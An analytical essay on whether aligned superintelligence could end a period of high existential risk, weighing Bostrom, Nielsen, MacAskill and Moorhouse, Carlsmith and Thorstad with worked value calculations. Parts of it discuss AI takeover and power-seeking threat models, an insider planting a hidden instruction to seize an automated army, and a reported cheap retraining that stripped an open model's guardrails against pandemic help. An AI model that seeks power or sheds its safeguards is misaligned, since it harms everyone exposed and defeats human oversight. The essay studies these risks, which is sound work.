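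Some dangers may be ones nobody has thought of. In 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) recounts that it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed would be inert took part in the reaction. Eight years earlier, physicists had calculated whether such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill almost everything on Earth, and that calculation was correct.

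A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, and might spot dangers long before anyone could create them. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first bomb. But a superintelligence would still need to measure some things. Even a cleverer designer might have been wrong about the lithium without the right experiment. Foreseeing a danger also helps only if whoever foresees it can stop others from going ahead.

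Ord's 2020 estimates included a chance of about one in 30 of catastrophe from man-made dangers that nobody had yet foreseen. If aligned AI eliminated every other risk but left this one in each century, the future after the peril would be worth only 29v. With two centuries of peril at 20% risk each, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 0.5v. Proponents therefore need AI to reduce the risk from unknown dangers as well as known ones. Their best reason to expect this is that inventions may run out as civilisation approaches technological maturity.

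### Keeping AI aligned, and stopping the rest

One aligned system does not prevent somebody else from building a misaligned one. Bernard asks how capable the aligned AI would have to be to stop its rivals, and what freedoms people would have to give up for that protection. Shulman answers that aligned AIs would vastly outnumber any newcomer, but that answer barely covers the early years, when several developers may have systems of similar ability and nobody has yet built AIs to police the others.

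An aligned AI might not stay aligned, either because outsiders corrupt it or because its goals diverge from those of humanity at the time. The copies, resets and tests that Finnveden and his co-authors propose would help to keep an AI's goals fixed. But human values change, so an AI with fixed goals could end up far from what people want. People could correct this if they were able to revise its goals, but an enemy could then try to use the same process. An institution meant to last for millions of years would have to balance these two risks the whole time.

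Developers' reports on current models are encouraging but limited. Anthropic's *System Card* for the language model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties, and that the company had judged the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, to be very low. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that model was its best-aligned yet by a significant margin, but also probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models.

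A model can be better aligned than its predecessor and still more dangerous. If it misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, it causes five times as much harm on average. For risk to fall, alignment therefore has to improve faster than AI's capacity for harm grows, and a developer's own tests of today's models cannot show that it will keep doing so once models surpass human ability.

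### The power that AI gives people

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that even an entirely obedient superintelligence could do great damage if it served Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. He thinks that focusing only on controlling AI misses the main danger, and that the important question is how much power the system confers on its user or on itself.

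Nielsen's argument begins with science in general. Quantum mechanics helped people make semiconductors and understand molecular biology, but also build nuclear weapons. Gene therapy requires viruses that can infect human cells and evade the immune system, which are also properties that someone designing a pandemic would want. He concludes that any deep enough understanding of nature can be used for good or ill.

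Superintelligence would speed up the discovery of both beneficial and harmful uses of knowledge. Defences might not keep pace, because they often require a whole society to act, and institutions change slowly. The worst case would be what Nielsen calls a *recipe for ruin*, a cheap and simple method that a small group could follow to cause a catastrophe. He thinks someone will probably find one eventually if discovery continues under existing institutions.

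Developers can train an AI to refuse to help, but Nielsen thinks such guardrails are unstable. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data for Evo 2, an AI model of genomes. The model did very badly when asked for viruses that infect humans. But the institute released it openly, and Nielsen thinks further training on the missing viruses would almost certainly remove this protection. He also cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that retrained an open language model for a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Even if one company's guardrails held, armies and other companies might want models without them.

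Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches safe. People prevent house fires with safer materials, smoke detectors, building codes and fire brigades, rather than by designing matches that refuse to burn houses. The United States was spending over $300 billion a year on such measures by 2014. He calls the equivalent work of making the world outside an AI system safe *external alignment*. He thinks it is slower and more expensive than work on the AI itself, and that companies have less reason to pay for it. Much ordinary alignment work also makes AI more useful to customers, so it may bring dangerous capabilities closer.

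Unlike a match, which cannot put out a fire, aligned AI could also reduce danger by designing vaccines, inspecting laboratories and policing other AIs. Most of the developments on Shulman's list are forms of external alignment carried out largely by machines. Nielsen also wants superintelligence to help increase what he calls the supply of safety, so he and Shulman differ mainly over how much aligned AI would achieve without new institutions to direct it.

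His argument is strongest if many groups have powerful AI and one of them can do enormous harm before anyone responds. It is weaker if a single responsible institution gets far enough ahead to build defences and control dangerous research, though that institution would then hold the power he worries about.

Nielsen also denies that civilisation can solve the problem permanently. Even AIs that had replaced humanity would have to worry about more powerful successors. Someone who expects lasting safety has to believe either that the series of successors will end, or that the chance of failing to handle the next generation will shrink rapidly each time.

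### A vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show how bad a recipe for ruin could be. Suppose Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret forever, because other scientists would rediscover it, and could hardly remove all glass and metal from the world. People who wanted to destroy cities would do so until someone found a way to stop them all.

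The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless they leave the *semi-anarchic default condition*. Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
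- Many people and states pursue their own interests, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half lasting over a decade. Most such disasters would not be existential catastrophes, so the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. Bostrom also defines a stronger version in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. He considers the ordinary version an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was more sceptical that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance.

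If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, ordinary policing would not be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. That is at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them tried once and police stopped 99.9% of the attempts, about eight would succeed. That might be survivable if each attack destroyed one city, but not if a single attack could kill everyone. Even if police stopped 99.99% of attempts, the chance of stopping them all would be only about 45%.

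Making people less violent would not help much either. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because one such person with a sufficiently destructive technology would be enough.

He therefore considers much stronger surveillance. In his *High-tech Panopticon*, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It might have to exist before the danger appeared, since someone could use a deadly method within hours or days of a blogger publishing it.

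Domestic surveillance would not stop governments from attacking one another. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, two governments that watched their citizens perfectly could still destroy each other. Bostrom argues that the world needs strong global governance for such dangers. The world would also need it against a dangerous enough pathogen, because a single country that refused to monitor its own laboratories could endanger everyone else.

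Aligned AI would make all of this easier. It could do most of the surveillance without showing private recordings to a human, and it could help enforce treaties. But it would not end the semi-anarchic condition unless people used it to do so. If every country had obedient AI and otherwise carried on much as before, the world might be no safer than it is today, and could be more dangerous.

Less intrusive surveillance may be possible. Nielsen mentions encryption that could let a company check DNA orders for dangerous sequences without reading them, and mathematical proofs that could let nuclear inspectors do their checks without learning a weapon's secrets. But he says nobody yet knows how to build surveillance that both provides safety and reliably prevents abuse by the people who run it.

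The hypothesis does not imply that humanity is doomed. People can close a vulnerability by developing affordable protection against it, and Bostrom grants that better policing and governance together could make most vulnerabilities manageable. But he warns that the surveillance used for such policing could also protect a despot from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good.

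### A century of inventions in ten years

The order in which inventions arrive matters, because a defence is of little use if the weapon comes first. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research could bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They imagine the last century compressed to this timetable, with the United States dropping an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

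Several possible new weapons would remain dangerous even if every AI did what its owner wanted. A large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth. A much larger industrial base could build far more nuclear warheads. Even defensive technology could lead to war, since a country that expected its rival to complete a perfect missile shield might attack before the shield was finished.

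MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the annual risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years. They also expect technologies that reduce the risk, including ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, better protective equipment and systems that track new pathogens. The level of risk depends partly on whether people build these early enough.

Faster progress can raise the risk per year without raising the total risk. Suppose a century of inventions carries a total risk of 20%. If those inventions all arrive within ten years, the annual risk rises from about 0.22% to 2.2%, but the total is still 20%. The total rises only if haste makes each invention more dangerous. If each became 50% more dangerous, the total would be about 28%. Faster progress could also reduce the risk from dangers that build up over time, such as accidental nuclear war, by bringing lasting safety sooner.

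Rapid progress therefore mainly threatens humanity's chances of reaching safety. It would keep risk high for centuries only if new dangers kept arriving or people made irreversible mistakes during the rush.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave some of these problems to aligned superintelligence, such as dangers from advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But new weapons may appear before AI is good enough to defend against them. People also need time to negotiate treaties and replace leaders, however good the advice they receive. And someone might use AI of intermediate ability to seize power, in which case the superintelligence that came later would belong to them.

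### Aligned with whom?

An AI can be aligned with its operator without being aligned with humanity. Being aligned with humanity would mean acting for the benefit of people in general, though people disagree about what that requires. Technical work on keeping an AI obedient to its operator does not settle who the operator should be.

Risk could stay high even with aligned AI if bad actors controlled it, and Bernard's argument includes the premise that they never do. His examples of bad actors include terrorists who want to do harm and people who use AI to take a larger share of the world's wealth and power. He also includes leaders with no interest in settling the stars, who might cause an existential catastrophe by staying on Earth if the value of the future depends on settlement. That conclusion depends on a demanding view of humanity's potential. In Thorstad's model, a civilisation that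 stayed on Earth with a post-peril risk of 0.1% would still have a future worth 999v.

Tyranny is a more serious problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a dictator could replace soldiers, police and officials with loyal robots and AI systems. Someone could also take over an automated army through a hidden instruction planted by an insider, and a leading AI company might be able to build its own army. They think this danger probably comes earlier than an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI to help people who already had some power than to take power alone.

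If such a regime made itself permanent, the resulting world tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, even though it would probably protect its subjects from extinction. The regime would have strong reasons to prevent nuclear war and plagues, and its surveillance would catch most terrorists. In a model that counts only survival, risk would therefore fall to a very low level and the time of perils would appear to be over.

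The difference affects how much reducing risk is worth. In the worked case, where two centuries of 20% risk are followed by a post-peril risk of 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth was worth about 16v. If there is a 50% chance that the safe period is a permanent tyranny whose centuries are worth nothing, the same cut is worth about 8v. If life under that tyranny is instead as bad as life today is good, the expected value of the safe period is zero and the cut is worth almost nothing.

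Lowering the chance of tyranny from 50% to 40% would be worth about 64v if tyrannical centuries are worth nothing, and about 128v if they are as bad as other centuries are good. So a person who expects AI to make some regime permanent may have more reason to work on who controls the AI than on whether humanity survives.

Protection against one kind of bad actor can make another more dangerous. Giving everyone access to the most powerful AI would give it to terrorists too. Restricting it to one government or company may keep it from terrorists, but that government or company could become a tyrant. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest keeping access wide while withholding especially dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons. They also want developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, even where the law allows it. This would give aligned AI some independence from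 its operator, but only if the operator could not remove the refusal. Guardrails have not been hard to remove so far.

They also propose power-sharing agreements, made before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, and so promise to respect each other's sovereignty whoever built it first. Once one country had built superintelligence, it would no longer have a reason to offer such a deal and might not have much reason to keep one. The other country would therefore need a way to enforce the agreement against a country with superintelligence.

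## Does the AI route depend on the singularity hypothesis?

Even if aligned superintelligence could keep people safe, somebody would first have to build it, preferably within a few centuries. The singularity hypothesis is the best-known account of how AI could become so capable so quickly. If the AI route to safety depends on that hypothesis, anyone who relies on the route also has to defend the hypothesis.

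### The three parts of the hypothesis

Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, follows Ammon Eden and colleagues in dividing the hypothesis into three parts:

- The quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents.
- Its growth accelerates because AI systems improve themselves, and each improvement makes them better at finding the next one.
- The growth lasts long enough to cause a discontinuity in human history, after which humanity's fate depends largely on machines far more intelligent than people.

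I.J. Good described the mechanism in 1966. He reasoned that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

Acceleration is a demanding condition. A quantity that grows by 2% every year doesn't meet it, because its percentage growth rate is constant even though the yearly additions get bigger. At that rate, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty. Most advocates expect faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18.

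The growth also has to last. World population rose so fast in the twentieth century that one famous model projected it would reach infinity in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion. In a forum discussion, Thorstad explained that a short burst of accelerating growth would be impressive but hardly a discontinuity. An advocate could instead claim that one or a few sudden leaps will produce superintelligence. Thorstad thinks this is harder to defend, and it abandons the appeal to self-improvement that traditionally supported the hypothesis.

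Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The meaning of such comparisons is unclear because there is no agreed scale for general intelligence. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the concept makes sense, and suggests that it could be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

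Someone can expect superintelligence without accepting the singularity hypothesis, because a century or two of ordinary research might produce it without an intelligence explosion.

### From safety to the singularity

Someone who thinks that the AI route depends on the singularity hypothesis could argue as follows.

1. Pessimists who believe that reducing existential risk has astronomical value need the peril to be short and the risk after it to be very low.
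2. Wisdom, wealth and space settlement will not bring this about in time, so AI has to.
3. AI could lower the risk that far only if it were vastly more capable than humans.
4. AI will become that capable soon enough only if it improves itself at an accelerating rate.
5. Pessimists therefore need the singularity hypothesis to defend the astronomical value thesis.

The conclusion applies to every existential risk, including those unrelated to AI. For example, a programme that eliminates this century's risk from pandemics, which Ord put at one in 30, would cut a total risk of 20% to about 16.7%. If the risk is also 20% in every later century, the programme is worth about 0.17v. If AI reduces the risk to 0.1% per century after two perilous centuries, the programme is worth about 27v. If AI reduces it to Shulman's one in a million, the programme is worth about 27,000v.

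The programme does the same work this century in all three cases, but its value differs by a factor of up to 160,000 because of a forecast about AI. A biologist who finds the singularity far-fetched may not realise that her reasons for preventing pandemics rely on a similar idea.

She can defend her work without that forecast, since 0.17v is still about 130 billion years of human life, but she would need another reason to call the work's value astronomical. Doubting that AI is dangerous would not be enough, because Ord's estimates of the other risks add up to about one in 15. If the risk stayed at that level, eliminating pandemics for a century would be worth half a century of human existence.

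The second step of the argument is open to challenge. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model offers one way around it, if rich societies do buy enough safety. A reader of Thorstad's 2022 forum post suggested that people may not need to know what will end the peril to expect it to end. Humanity's long survival suggests that existential risk was low for most of history. Many everyday dangers, such as an infection or a gunshot that misses, rise and then fall back. The reader could think of hardly any that stay as high as one in four for many periods in a row.

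The reader accepted that dangers which have risen rarely fall far below their original level, so this comparison might support a return to something like Ord's natural risk of 0.01% per century, but not a fall to one in a million. Another reader objected that existential risk now comes mainly from technology, so an argument that ignores technology is probably mistaken.

### Whose claim is it?

Thorstad supplied the main parts of this argument, but he does not seem to have combined them in print. In *High risk, low reward*, he left out the AI route because it raised too many questions for one paper. At the end of the published singularity paper, he considers what doubts about the singularity hypothesis would mean for uploading human minds, sharing the profits of AI companies, and the danger from AI. He does not discuss the time of perils there, and he mentions a singleton only as a threat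 to humanity, not as a protector.

An earlier version, the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), has a section on implications for longtermism, but that section is about whether AI is as dangerous as people think. Thorstad cites Ord's 10% and MacAskill's 3% estimates of existential risk from AI, and argues that they lack a firm scientific basis if they rely on reasoning like Bostrom's.

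That criticism lowers the risk people should expect this century, but it weakens the astronomical value thesis far less than the dependence claim, which removes the safety they expect afterwards. In the worked case, where two centuries of 20% risk are followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v. The cut is worth 9v if the perilous risk is 10% per century, and only 0.1v if the safe period never comes.

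In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from December 2025, Thorstad (2025) still lists the time of perils hypothesis and the claim that AI and biological threats pose a serious near-term risk as separate claims that the case for longtermism needs. He does not mention the singularity hypothesis there.

Thorstad came closest to the dependence claim in 2022, when he told readers of his forum post that views about AI might end up providing much of the support for the astronomical value thesis. He also mentioned that he was writing about the singularity hypothesis. A reader of Harris's summary later made the link directly, saying that the AI argument usually relies on the imminent arrival of godlike AI. The full argument therefore comes from combining Thorstad's two papers, and he is not responsible for its faults.

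### Speed and capability

The fourth step of the argument assumes that only accelerating growth would be fast enough. This assumption can be tested with Thorstad's model of the perils, because speed and capability affect different parts of the model. Speed helps determine N, the number of perilous centuries, while capability affects r_l, the post-peril risk, which also depends on how long the protection lasts.

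Suppose there is no intelligence explosion, and AI improves by only 2% a year from the human level. It would take about 350 years to become a thousand times as capable, so the time of perils might last four centuries instead of one. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has a 51% chance of surviving the three extra centuries. The crucial factor, which measures how much an action improves the prospect of a safe future, is therefore about half as large. If the risk is 50% per century, it is an eighth as large.

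The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the post-peril risk is 0.1% and AI makes people safe once it is a thousand times as capable as humans. The values are calculated from Thorstad's two-period formula and do not appear in his papers.

| How AI improves | Time to a thousandfold gain | Centuries of peril | Value at 20% risk | Value at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
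| Bostrom's explosion | 18 months | 1 | 20v | 50v |
| Doubling every two years | 20 years | 1 | 20v | 50v |
| 2% a year | 350 years | 4 | 10v | 6v |
| 1% a year | 700 years | 7 | 5v | 0.9v |

Explosive growth has no advantage over doubling every two years in a model with century-long time steps. Even if we measure time in years, waiting 20 years instead of 18 months lowers humanity's chance of reaching safety by only about 4% when existential risk is 20% per century.

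The post-peril risk matters much more than the length of the peril. Each tenfold reduction in post-peril risk makes the action about ten times as valuable. At a perilous risk of 20%, shortening the peril from four centuries to one only doubles the action's value. The length of the peril becomes important if the perilous risk is very high or AI improves very slowly.

According to Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the highest estimates of value often assume that risk is 10 to 20% this century, falls by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million or a billion years. Explosive growth would help to explain why risk falls so soon, but not why it then stays low.

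Keeping the risk low for so long is a severe requirement. If the risk fell by five orders of magnitude, from 20% to two in a million per century, a civilisation would last about 50 million years on average, but its chance of lasting a billion years would be only about two in a billion. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be about seven in 100 million per century.

The AI route therefore depends more on very great and lasting capability than on explosive growth. Shulman's comment in the EA Forum entry fits this, since he expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries rather than a few months. Explosive growth would also not be enough for safety, because AI could become a thousand times as capable as humans in 18 months and still be misaligned, serve a tyrant, or lose its original goals after ten thousand years.

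The table may make slow growth look safer than it is, because it keeps the risk constant while AI improves. Several centuries with AI powerful enough to be dangerous but not yet able to protect people might be worse than the present.

But rapid growth could also raise the risk. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an explosion would by default leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Suppose AI takes 20 years to become capable enough to end the perils, and people use the time to keep this century's risk at 20%. Humanity then has an 80% chance of reaching safety. If an explosion produces equally capable AI in 18 months but raises the century's risk to 40%, the chance is 60%. Someone who hopes AI will end the perils may therefore have reason to hope it does not improve explosively.

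AI might also stop improving well before it is a thousand times as capable as humans. It is unclear whether it could still provide lasting safety, because nobody knows how much capability that takes. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes only human-level AI, but it also assumes an institution that already dominates the world. If AI stopped improving, civilisation would at least avoid the endless series of more powerful successors that worries Nielsen. But people and AIs would keep inventing things, and the existing AIs might be unable to contain some of the resulting dangers.

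### If AI can destroy, can it protect?

Pessimists can answer doubts about AI's capability by pointing out that anyone who fears AI could kill everyone already accepts that it will be extraordinarily powerful. A reader made this point to Thorstad in 2022, arguing that an AI able to wipe out humans on other planets could also greatly reduce existential risk if it were aligned. Thorstad agreed that the point was important but left the question open.

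Thorstad argues that a superintelligent machine could defeat colonists on Mars. One could reply that such a machine, if aligned, could presumably also find a hidden weapons laboratory. But Thorstad was working from the pessimists' assumptions, so he does not have to believe that anyone will build such a machine. Pessimists who do believe it have a stronger basis for arguing that an aligned one could make humanity safer.

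However, destroying humanity may be much easier than protecting it permanently, because defences have to stop every attack, including those that use new methods.

Preventing catastrophes may also require different skills from causing one. An AI that was brilliant at designing viruses and poor at everything else might be able to kill everyone, but it would be little help in preventing a nuclear war. Aligned AI also has to work within limits that a hostile system can ignore. It may need permission to search a laboratory, and it has to keep people safe without oppressing them.

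The ability to cause a catastrophe is closer to the ability to provide lasting protection for some kinds of catastrophe than for others. To leave people alive but permanently powerless, a misaligned AI would have to put down every rebellion, defeat rival AIs, and avoid destroying itself or losing power to its successors. Lasting protection requires similar abilities. Anyone who fears permanent rule by AI therefore has good reason to think that aligned AI could provide permanent safety.

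An AI would not need to keep working for long to cause human extinction, which would be permanent even if the AI broke down a week after killing everyone.

### Danger without superintelligence

Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, the source of Bernard's first five premises, assumes much less than the singularity hypothesis. Carlsmith considers AI systems that can plan, understand their situation, and outperform people at tasks that bring power. Power is useful for almost any goal, so misaligned systems may seek it, and humans could permanently lose control.

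According to Thorstad, Carlsmith replaces the "cognitive superpowers" of Bostrom's superintelligence with more ordinary abilities. They include hacking, acquiring money, coordinating, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, but thinks they face three hurdles:

- If AI becomes powerful slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is harder to show that AI would form a singleton.
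- If AI is less powerful, it is harder to show that it could cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short.
- If the danger is more distant, it is harder to show that people should act now. Safety methods designed for today's systems may not work on later ones, and future generations may be better informed and richer.

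Thorstad raises these as problems for the claim that AI is dangerous, but they are also problems for the claim that AI will make people safe. Without a singleton, the world would lack the single authority that Bostrom hoped would end wars and arms races. If hacking, money and influence might not be enough for an AI to destroy humanity, they are unlikely to be enough for it to protect humanity from every future weapon for a million years. And if powerful AI arrives later, the time of perils may last longer.

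A pessimist can therefore argue that AI is dangerous from a premise too weak to show that AI would later make people safe. If AI reached the level of capability in Carlsmith's argument and then stopped improving, it might pose a high risk in every century and never be able to remove that risk. Unless something else made people safe, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth only 0.1v, however convincing the argument that AI is dangerous.

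But Carlsmith's argument doesn't imply that AI would stop advancing at that point. Power-seeking systems might be the main danger this century, and superintelligence might provide protection a few centuries later. At a risk of 20% per century, a time of perils lasting four centuries reduces the value of lowering risk now by only about half. The pessimist then needs to assume that AI will eventually become capable enough to provide lasting protection, and that it will actually do so. This premise is stronger than Carlsmith's but weaker than the singularity hypothesis.

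### Protection without superintelligence

Perhaps AI less capable than superintelligence could help people become much safer. A reader of Thorstad's forum post pointed out that engineers routinely make failures in products such as computers and aircraft thousands of times less likely. They can do this by combining independent safeguards. If each safeguard halves the risk, eleven are enough to reduce it from 20% to 0.01%.

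Existential risk is harder to reduce through engineering than the risk of plane crashes, because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards the way aircraft designers learn from a crash. Safeguards may also fail together, especially if an intelligent attacker looks for a weakness they share. The reader accepted that the calculation changes if a single person could destroy the world, because a larger population would then mean more danger.

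AI could help with these problems while humans stayed in charge, for example by simulating disasters so that people need not live through them. *Duration of the time of perils* reproduces a list by Shulman, and several of its items, such as cheap germ detection and local production, seem to depend more on good engineering than on superhuman minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think AI could improve how societies reason together, though they warn that it could distort that reasoning instead.

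The value of this middle route depends on how far it lowers the risk. If institutions strengthened by AI reduce the risk from 20% this century to 2% in each later century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1v. The same cut is worth about 10v if the later risk is 0.2% per century, and about 100v if it is 0.02%. These values may not be astronomical unless later centuries are much better than this one, but they are all much larger than the 0.1v of the Simple Model.

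The reduction does not have to be fast. Suppose institutions halve the risk every century for a thousand years, until it reaches about 0.02%, and then keep it there. The risk would need to fall by only about 0.7% a year. Humanity would have about a 65% chance of surviving the thousand years, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 83v. If superintelligence brought the same safety at the end of this century, the cut would be worth about 102v. The gradual route keeps about four fifths of the value because the risk falls substantially in the first few centuries.

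It is much less clear that institutions could keep improving for a thousand years. They would have to deal with technologies nobody has imagined yet, and the last reductions in risk might be the hardest. The middle route would probably work best if AI improved slowly enough for laws and agencies to keep up, so people who favour it have little reason to want an intelligence explosion. But reducing the risk to one in a million might require AI far better than humans at noticing and stopping new dangers.

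## Does the evidence support growth to superintelligence?

How soon AI could end the time of perils, and how safe it could then make people, depends on how fast and how far it improves. For decades, people debated these questions using general arguments and the history of other technologies. Economists have since built models with measurable parameters, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research.

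### The case for explosive growth

Machines that design ever better machines, as I.J. Good envisioned, will not produce an intelligence explosion if each one improves on the last by less and less. David Chalmers addressed this problem with his *proportionality thesis*, which holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 73rd successor will be about a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine.

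Chalmers expected the gains to grow, if anything. His evidence was that Alan Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person seems to have been enough for him to design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important.

Bostrom described the process with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

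Suppose the system does all the research on itself, and its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI, where k is a constant. The solution is exponential growth, I = I₀e^(kt), in which every doubling takes the same time.

Now suppose that recalcitrance equals 1/I, so that progress gets easier as the system gets more intelligent. The equation becomes dI/dt = kI², and its solution is

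I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t)

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling of intelligence takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and intelligence becomes infinite after two years. Bostrom's example of infinite growth in 18 months also includes researchers outside the system, who at first contribute as much to its improvement as it does.

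He used computing history to justify assuming that recalcitrance falls. If systems double in capacity every 18 months while the effort stays roughly constant, the same effort must be producing ever larger gains. He also suggested ways progress could become easier, such as better hardware, larger training libraries, or a single clever insight into software.

### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He thinks the singularity hypothesis predicts extraordinary growth, so its advocates need many excellent reasons to support it. He then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

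Good ideas become harder to find, because people make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up that pace only by putting vastly more labour and money into research.

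Even a slight decline in the gain from each cycle of self-improvement matters over many cycles. In the example with gains of 10%, suppose each gain is a tenth smaller than the last, so that 10% is followed by 9% and then 8.1%. Intelligence would then never exceed about 2.65 times its starting level, however many successors the machines designed.

Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If programmers can eliminate nine tenths of a program's running time but can't reduce the rest, the program can become at most ten times faster. AI development also relies on mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient.

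Chips also face physical limits. The transistors in the best chips were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips overheat.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

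Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence too thin. Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries remained, so his success does not show that progress will stay easy. Some of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad accepts that several of Bostrom's suggestions would improve AI, but sees no reason to think the improvements would be large and lasting enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

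His reply to Bostrom's history of computing is weaker. Thorstad says the evidence suggests that recalcitrance in hardware rose, because doubling a chip's capacity took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. But Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more *unit*. With transistor counts doubling every two years, engineers by 2014 were adding about three million times as many transistors per chip each year as they had in 1971, for eighteen times the effort. By Bostrom's definition, recalcitrance had fallen by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence rose in step with transistor counts, Bostrom's equation would still produce hyperbolic growth.

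Thorstad's reply therefore depends on his last objection. If each *doubling* of hardware adds only one unit of intelligence, recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold. The disagreement is largely about how to measure intelligence.

### The problem of scale, and progress since 2024

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that whether growth looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Researchers measure chess programs by Elo rating, which is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise tenfold each decade, which is exponential growth. Nobody has shown that either scale is the right one for intelligence.

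Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence with consistent exponential growth. One candidate now is the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

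But Ord points out that the horizon resembles the average time a machine runs before it fails. The horizon could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on METR's kind of task, even if the model was still poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

Thorstad himself suggested measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, and pointed to François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. AI systems have since nearly mastered the first version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5%.

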